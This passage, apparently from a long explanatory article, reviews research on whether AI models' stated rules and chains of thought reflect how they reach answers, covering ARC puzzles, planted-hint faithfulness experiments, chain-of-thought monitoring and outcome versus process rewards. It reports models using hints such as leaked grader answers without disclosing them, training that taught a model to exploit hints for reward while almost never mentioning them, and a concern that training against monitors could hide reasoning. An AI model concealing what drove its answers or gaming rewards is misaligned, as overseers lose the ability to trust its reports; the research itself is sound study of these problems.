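The unintended rules were also less reliable. The published percentages imply that, on text, the three models gave 772 intended rules and got the grid right in 89% of those cases. They gave 312 unintended but valid rules and got the grid right in only 51%. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty, because a model is more likely to give an unintended rule on a hard task, where it may also make mistakes in drawing the grid. But a rule that fits two or three demonstrations by coincidence should also often fail on the next grid.

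Such coincidences repeatedly came from the numbers used to encode colours. In one task, the solver must find the cells of a secondary colour and spread that colour to the cells above. The secondary colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations, so o3's rule began by finding the largest number in the grid. Other unintended rules were long procedures. For example, to extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 proposed deleting the background, pushing the remaining cells to the left and searching each row for its shortest repeating block.

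### Right rules with wrong grids

When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy fell sharply, but the quality of their rules fell less. In the next table, "intended rule" is the share of all 480 tasks for which the model gave the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
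|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. In the task with the column of shapes, o3 correctly said to delete the highest and lowest shapes but then produced the wrong grid.

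Psychologists would call this a gap between *performance*, the score on a test, and *competence*, the general ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell gives the example of Jean Piaget, who saw that babies under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies may know this but be unable to remember the toy or coordinate the movements needed to reach it. For the models, the obstacle was often visual perception. The team judged that misreading the picture, for example by getting the grid's dimensions wrong, contributed to errors in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) similarly attributes about 80% of failures on puzzles of this type to perception.

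Stating a rule is also easier than applying it, and a correct verbal rule may not be precise enough to apply. The 40.0% may therefore somewhat overstate what o3 could do with better visual perception.

When the puzzles are given as text, grid accuracy alone gives a misleading comparison between models. o3 beat Claude by 20 points on grid accuracy, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude lost some points to formatting, such as putting brackets around the rows. Accepting other formats would have raised its score from 55.0% to 59.2% with tools and from 60.2% to 72.5% without them. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects the difficulty of copying a large grid without error. o3 did worst on "clean up" tasks, which require reproducing most of the grid with the stray cells removed. It got 47% of them right, compared with 89% for people, but it beat people by 19 points on counting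 tasks, whose answers are often a single row or column.

### Did the models use the rules they stated?

These findings assume that the models used their stated rules to produce the grids, but a model's account of its own reasoning isn't always faithful. After excluding unclear rules and invalid grids, Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it read text or images.

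A model's stated rule is weaker evidence of the rule it used when its grid is correct than when its grid is wrong. If an unintended rule and the intended one give the same answer on the test grid, a model could have used one and stated the other. In about 150 text tasks, though, a model stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations and then got the grid wrong. If it had been applying the intended rule, it would usually have got the grid right. To settle the cases with correct grids, someone could redraw the test grid so that the two rules give different answers, for example by putting a dense shape at the bottom of the pile.

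The models' rules also vary from one attempt to the next. The team ran 48 of the text tasks three times, and each model gave rules in the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of those tasks. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks. So an unintended rule on one attempt doesn't mean that the model can't grasp the concept, as it may just have given the first rule it found that fit.

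### How fair is the comparison with people?

Sorting the rules takes judgement. Annotators gave the same label 84.8% of the time, and the team discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.70, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. This κ is decent but leaves room for bias, especially since rules that mention "colour 8" or "non-zero cells" are easy to recognise as a machine's.

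The labels can be debatable. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers list this as a substitute for the real concept, although having an open path to the edge is close to what "outside" means. The rule is still flawed, because it would leave the middle of a thick shape in place, where the cells don't touch any black.

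The data for people is less complete. The original experimenters collected rules only for correct grids, and 18.8% of those grids had no rule or one too unclear to classify. Excluding these grids raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules among people's correct grids from 7.3% to 8.9%. If all of them had come from unintended or incorrect rules, the share would be 26.1%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many people probably didn't bother to explain their rule clearly, but the true difference between people and o3 could well be smaller than the headline figures suggest.

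People also saw colours where the models were given digits, so the digits could not have misled them. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because 30% of o3's correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules when it was given images. Some of those rules may have come from misreading the images.

In a later experiment, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and tested GPT-5.2, a newer model. Its accuracy on ARC's public evaluation tasks fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers infer that the model has adapted too closely to the usual encoding and may be exploiting the digits. Both are plausible, but the symbols also remove some legitimate help, because a 0 suggests an empty background and models have surely read far more grids of digits than of punctuation.

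### From "shortcuts" to "less abstract"

The team published the study in October 2025 and revised it under a new title in October 2026. The first version's abstract said the best models' rules were frequently based on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The revised version mostly calls them less abstract than people's rules, although its appendix still sorts them by type of shortcut. The main figures hardly changed. The share of correct grids with unintended or incorrect rules fell from 28% to 27% for o3 and from 8% to 7% for people. The revision also measures how well rules matched grids, which the first version had left to future work.

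The new wording is more cautious, which seems reasonable given that the unintended rules had a 51% success rate. About half of them failed on the next grid, as a shortcut would, but others may work on almost any grid and just describe the task in an unusual way. Whether those rules should count as faults is a separate question.

The team counted words to support the new description. People's rules mentioned objects much more often than the models' did, even among rules labelled as intended, and used more words for the task's concept in 13 of the 16 groups. However, all 914 model rules in this comparison came from runs on text, and a solver given rows of digits will naturally write about cells and numbers rather than the shapes visible in a picture. A comparison with rules from the image runs would be fairer. The team calls the results on concept words preliminary.

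### Newer models

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are all from 2025, and models have since nearly exhausted these puzzles. According to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, the strongest models released in November 2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97% and 98%, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. The same models score between 93.8% and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and at least 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

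Accuracy can also understate ability because scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test's setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the system preserved its reasoning.

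High scores don't show which rules the models use, and researchers have only partly checked this. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each task, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary grids right but passed all five extra parts on only 21% to 58% of tasks.

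Much of that drop could be ordinary error. GPT-5.4 passed all five parts on about 47% of tasks, as would a model that got each part right 86% of the time and made unrelated mistakes. Models also often contradicted a rule for which they had just written a correct program, which is stronger evidence. But each part ran in a fresh conversation, so a model may have found a different rule the second time, as o3 often did on ConceptARC. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five parts on only 1% to 8%. There is no human score for comparison, because the team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way.

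Another method infers the rule from the wrong answer itself, without relying on anyone's description of their own rule. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a correct program for each ARC task. They had a language model edit a few lines until the program produced the same wrong grid as a particular person or model. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they considered. The recovered programs were often simpler than the correct ones, for both people and models. Of the human errors they could reproduce, only 1.7% followed a rule that fit every demonstration, while 20.9% followed one that fit some of them.

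By contrast, for 52% of its wrong grids on ConceptARC text tasks, o3 stated an unintended rule that fit all the demonstrations. The puzzles and methods are too different for a direct comparison. A search that starts from the correct program will also tend to miss strange rules about colour numbers, and it can't explain right answers because the correct program already reproduces them.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* comes closest to checking rules on the newer games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. However, they were trying to explain failures, and other models have since overtaken both. None of these studies covers the models that now score 98.5%, so it is unknown how many of their correct grids come from the intended rules.

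## Explanations that leave out the cue

A reasoning model's chain of thought, like the rules that models stated for the grid puzzles, may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though it appears to.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. A language model's chain isn't guaranteed to be faithful, because the model produces each word through many layers of calculation that the text doesn't show. The model can also bypass the chain and draw on the question directly when it answers. A misleading hint in the question can therefore change the answer while the chain stays almost the same, a failure that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats as typical. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta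 Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that he doubted the usual training of such models encourages faithful chains.

### Invalid, unfaithful and incomplete explanations

Suppose a model has to multiply 12 by 15, and a note in the question gives the answer, 180. Its explanation could go wrong in several ways:

- An *invalid* explanation contains a step that is false or doesn't follow. The model writes that 12 × 10 is 130 and 12 × 5 is 50, which makes 180. The two errors cancel out.
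- An *unfaithful* explanation misreports what determined the answer. The model copies 180 from the note but writes that 12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 5 is 60, which makes 180.
- An *incomplete* explanation is accurate but leaves something out. The model really does the multiplication and also relies on the note to confirm it, but writes down only the multiplication.

An explanation containing two errors that cancel out is invalid, but it can be faithful if the model really made both errors. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses cancelling errors as its example of a failure that a test of final answers would miss. Someone can find these errors by checking the arithmetic. But the model that copied the answer and the model that multiplied wrote exactly the same words, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

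### Planted hints

In the usual experiment, researchers plant a cue and check whether it changes the answer and whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples arranged so that the answer was always the first option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that planted cues of this kind systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

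Unlike Turpin, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models. In 2025, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, and a piece of grading code that gave the answer away. They counted a hint as used if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young reports that in those cases Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so the models had not omitted it for lack of room.

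Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly, but they then levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, with 498 questions from the same two tests. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a switch to the hinted answer was easy to notice. Artifacts in a dataset usually point to the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a model used them. The table shows the five hints that Young added as text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method counted any chain with certain keywords, such as "professor", and asked three other models about the rest.

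| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

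According to Claude, the models disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly mattered. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 74.8% of the time, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for disclosure was broader, so the difference is not evidence that the model improved.

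The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the criterion. Nearly all the chains mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them Claude did not rate the argument as depending on the professor's opinion. A chain might mention the opinion, set it aside, and reach the same answer through a separate argument. Whether that counts as disclosure is debatable, since a reader would at least know the hint was there.

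Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there was nothing to disclose. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, and it produced 186 switches in about 6,000 runs. If chance produced as many switches with each of the other hints, the disclosure rate for the first row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The last row would rise only from 79.4% to 84%, because its hint caused many more switches.

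A rougher count, by keywords alone, found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, though a prompt to select one option does not call for a discussion of sources. The omission still affects outsiders, who mostly have to rely on answers and summaries because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

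Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found signs of unfaithfulness on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ, and justifies each with a different argument. Reasoning models also showed such signs, though less often than other models.

### Hints that work through the text

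When an explanation omits a hint, the rest of it may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many chains of thought that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They mostly tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on science and general-knowledge questions. When a hint had changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful by the usual standard.

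They then measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the chain of thought. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a certain question and a certain chain. The plain chain is the one it wrote without the hint, and the hinted chain is the one it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, plain chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

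indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

If the chain only justified a decision already made, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor's hint, it was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect. The hint changed the argument, which then helped change the answer. With an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, as expected if the models simply copied the key.

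This is good evidence that the text helped produce the answer. But a reader would still not learn from it that the model had argued for this answer because of the professor. An incomplete explanation can be as unhelpful as an unfaithful one for finding out which cue a model used.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They found that when they sampled 16 chains per question, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. They take this as a sign that single chains leave things out for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its chains would also have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and anyone reading just one chain would usually find no mention. The model that judged the chains was also unreliable. When the researchers checked it by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and taking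 16 samples gives such false alarms more chances to occur.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

Researchers can also test what the text contributes by changing it. For *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned to write only the path. Others learned to write a *trace* first, listing the cells that the standard search algorithm A* would consider and rule out. For a third set, the researchers shuffled the traces in the training data so that each maze came with a different maze's trace.

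The table shows how often the models found a correct path. They trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, and the researchers tested them on 1,000 new mazes of each type.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Corridors without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
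| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The irrelevant traces helped at least as much as the correct ones. Models trained on correct traces also sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. This happened in 19% of the correct answers for the model trained and tested on randomly placed walls.

However, the experiment changed the traces used in training, and nobody gave a wrong trace to a model that relied on its trace. Training on shuffled traces probably teaches a model to ignore them and work out the path internally, whereas training on correct traces may teach it to rely on them, so that a mistake in its trace leads to a wrong path. This could explain why shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while shuffling all of them restored it. The group got largely similar results when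 it fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. But mazes are a narrow task with a fixed trace format, so the results don't show that a large model's written steps are irrelevant when it solves a word problem.

### Dots instead of steps

If the content of the text can be irrelevant, its extra length might help. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes, so more tokens allow more calculation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the steps with a row of dots in a tiny model with 34 million parameters. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list of numbers added up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. With twelve items, the model got 100% right with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

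Each dot gave the network a place to add one pair of numbers and look for a third. This works because no pair depends on the result of another. When later steps depend on earlier results, written steps can carry those results forward, but dots can't. According to the theory that Pfau and colleagues review, a long enough chain of thought lets a model solve kinds of problem that it could not otherwise solve, while any practical number of dots leaves it limited to problems whose parts it can work on in parallel.

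The model learned to use the dots only if its training data included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. When trained with dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of fourteen items, no better than without dots. Two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on ordinary questions.

Newer models gain a little from filler text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task that involves adding two facts, and that counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The dots or numbers had to come after the question, so that the model could use the space to work on it. These gains show that some calculation can happen without leaving any trace in the words, but not that it happens behind an ordinary chain of thought. They are also small compared with what written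 steps can add on hard problems.

### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, examined ordinary chains of thought one sentence at a time. They treated each sentence as a step and made small changes to its numbers, such as adding 2, or deleted the sentence if it had none. Then they cut the chain off after that step, asked for the final result, and measured the probability of the answer the model had originally given. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is the average size of the two effects:

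score = (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|) / 2

For example, if altering a step lowers the probability from 90% to 89% in one case and has no effect in the other, its score is 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some were checks, in which a model appeared to verify its solution but did not use the result. Few steps on CommonsenseQA contained numbers, so the team had GPT-5 rewrite the steps instead. Most steps on that test also had low scores.

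The method probably exaggerates how many steps are useless. It makes the model answer immediately after each step, but an early step may matter only because later ones build on it. Setting up an equation, for example, can be essential even though the model can't yet solve it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is "greedy" and can miss such steps. A model may also state a result twice and need only one of the copies, so changing either one alone has no effect.

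They found that they could delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps and keep most of the accuracy. But the model may have needed the deleted steps to write the ones that remained. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote chains that were a third shorter from the start, 488 tokens instead of 732, and still got 88% of MATH questions right. (The paper describes the change in length as a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what remained.) A good part of the original text was therefore unnecessary, at least on problems that this model could already mostly solve. Unnecessary text can still be faithful, though, since people also write out checks that they don't need.

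Kambhampati draws a more general conclusion from such results. He told Quanta Magazine that he regards the intermediate text as "mumblings", like the words people mutter to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model does "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the text helps by making a correct answer easier to retrieve, whatever the words mean to a reader. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to calling this text thinking. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

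The maze results fit Kambhampati's view well, and he accepts that reasoning models can solve hard problems. But on some problems, models need to write down the particular steps the problem requires, which they should not need to do if the meaning of the words hardly mattered.

### Problems that need written steps

Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any reasoning, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model was unlikely to guess correctly, and a right answer meant that it had used the clue. One clue was a note about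 a software update that gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin, plus 4,002.

METR first measured whether a model could work out each clue without a chain of thought. It then collected 21,272 successful attempts with clues that the models could not work out without one. In all but three attempts, the chain of thought mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. Those three may have been labelling errors.

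This standard is looser than Anthropic's. METR would accept a chain in which a model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream, as long as it then did the right calculation with them. The chains nearly always showed the calculation, but they were often misleading about where the answer came from. By the stricter standard, which requires a model to give that source, the models were unreliable even on hard clues.

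That was enough to expose the use of a clue. METR gave another model, o3, the problem and the chain, but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. Its success rate was about 99% even on clues that needed no written steps, perhaps because an answer without a derivation looks suspicious. But if only one solution in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the solutions o3 flagged would be genuine. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

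In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested eleven newer models without such a prompt. Their simple hints stated a wrong answer outright. A harder hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. All eleven models sometimes followed the simple hints without mentioning them. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, which gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was only 3 points. The harder hints barely increased how often the models chose the hinted answer, and when the models did use these hints, they wrote out the calculation.

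This experiment provides few examples of models using the harder hints, perhaps because those hints took too much work to use. METR's experiment provides stronger evidence about such hints. Together, the two experiments suggest that a chain of thought is most informative when a model can't reach the answer without it, and least informative about cues that take no work to use. Most cues in common-sense tests are easy to use. A model can detect that one answer is longer or contains the word "not" without writing anything down.

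Which problems need written steps also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models had to write out multi-digit multiplication, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do it without writing anything. When Dhoot and Hao gave models hints that they could work out without writing anything down, the models still usually showed the working. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against chain-of-thought monitors.

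## Training that rewards only the final answer

In 2022, researchers trained a language model on explanations it had written itself, and kept every explanation that ended in the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated a simple loop:

1. Show the model about ten questions with written explanations, then have it explain and answer every training question.
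2. Keep the explanations that led to the right answer.
3. For the other questions, reveal the right answer and have the model try again. Keep the new explanation if it ends with that answer, and remove the hint from the question.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the result.

On CommonsenseQA, the method raised accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%. But nobody checked the explanations, and some didn't support the answer. One question says that a singer's foot got caught on a wire and asks what small thing he had. The model correctly chose "stumble", explaining that the answer must be something "that would cause the singer to stumble". Another asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. The model's explanation for "tree" was that squirrels are not small dogs.

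A training signal that depends only on the final answer is an *outcome reward*. It gives a lucky guess exactly as much credit as a sound derivation, and on multiple-choice questions lucky guesses are common. CommonsenseQA has five options. Suppose GPT-J at the start reasoned soundly on a share q of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Then

q + (1 − q)/5 = 0.366

which makes q about 0.21. Guesses would account for 0.79 × 0.2, or 16%, of all questions, and so for about 43% of the first batch of explanations that the loop kept. Real guesses aren't random, but the share could easily be this large.

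The explanations still improved. Zelikman and colleagues had 20 crowd workers rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and the workers were 30% more likely to favour those written after training. When the researchers made the model's output more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers came with bad reasoning, and on addition problems the written working became nonsense. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning when the model can easily guess the right answer, as it can with yes-or-no questions.

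### How common faulty steps are

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) measured how often flawed reasoning led to right answers in 10,734 solutions by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, a model might find 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and getting 12. The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is actually 16. The table shows the share of right answers with flawed reasoning on ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (word problems for schoolchildren) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

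| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These figures depend heavily on the definition of "flawed". Three language models scored each step as 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the scores of a solution's steps and called the solution flawed if the average was below 0.8. A five-step solution with one wrong step can therefore pass with a score of 0.8, even if every later step depends on the wrong one, while a two-step solution with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and fails. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.657, which is decent but means they disagreed on many steps. The 50% to 69% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of solutions with untidy reasoning,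 and the share of answers that rest on a bad argument could be much lower.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference in stronger models, using solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model had corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer.

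Only two of the 154 lacked a valid argument for the answer. Part of one question asked whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned from a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

Faulty arguments are more common on problems where flawed reasoning can lead to the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) picked 32 mathematics problems that a weaker model had solved only through bad reasoning. It reports faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

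### Outcome rewards can also improve the steps

Current reasoning models learn from outcome rewards on a much larger scale than STaR did. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the dominant method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The method then calculates

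advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

and makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this favours sound reasoning even though nothing checks the steps. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. With a large group and a standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are

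sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common as long as α is greater than β. Suppose a question has two options, and half of the solutions are sound and always right while the other half are guesses. The average reward is 0.75 and σ is 0.43. Every right answer, guessed or not, gets an advantage of +0.58, and every wrong answer gets −1.73. The sound solutions average +0.58, and the guesses average −0.58 because half of them are wrong.

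The argument fails for a reliable shortcut. If a cue gives the right answer to every training question, β is 1, and outcome rewards don't discourage its use. If the model also sometimes slips when it reasons properly, so that α is 0.9, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. When several ways of solving a problem earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour any of them, and a tiny change in it can switch the model from one to another.

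Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on Qwen2.5-32B, comparing the model before and after outcome training on mathematics. Earlier research had found that the untrained version catches up if both get enough attempts at a problem, which suggested that training adds no new ability. But with many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of including the right one. When the researchers counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 contests, however many attempts they allowed.

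The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on a third that included many physics problems. In the team's own training run, the model eventually got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with several votes per solution and some checks by hand. Such judges often miss faults when the answer is right, so the real share of sound solutions was probably lower both before and after training, though the improvement still seems real.

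### Rewarding the steps

A *process reward* depends on whether the individual steps are correct. In the usual version, it works like this:

1. Split each of many solutions into steps.
2. Have people or a program label each step as right or wrong.
3. Train a *process reward model* to predict these labels.
4. Have it score the steps of new solutions, and combine the scores, for example by taking the lowest.
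5. Use the result to choose among finished solutions, or as the reward in further training.

An outcome reward gives full credit to the earlier solution that gets 12 × 15 right through two errors that cancel out. A process reward model might give the two wrong products probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 of being correct and the final sum 0.95. The solution as a whole would then score only 0.02, because its lowest step score determines its overall score.

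*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) traces this approach to two papers. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared outcome and process supervision on school word problems. Both gave similar numbers of right answers, but sound steps required either process supervision or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best previous system. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems, then had reward models pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, and the one trained on outcomes did so 72.4% of the time. This comparison tested choosing among solutions, not training the model that writes them.

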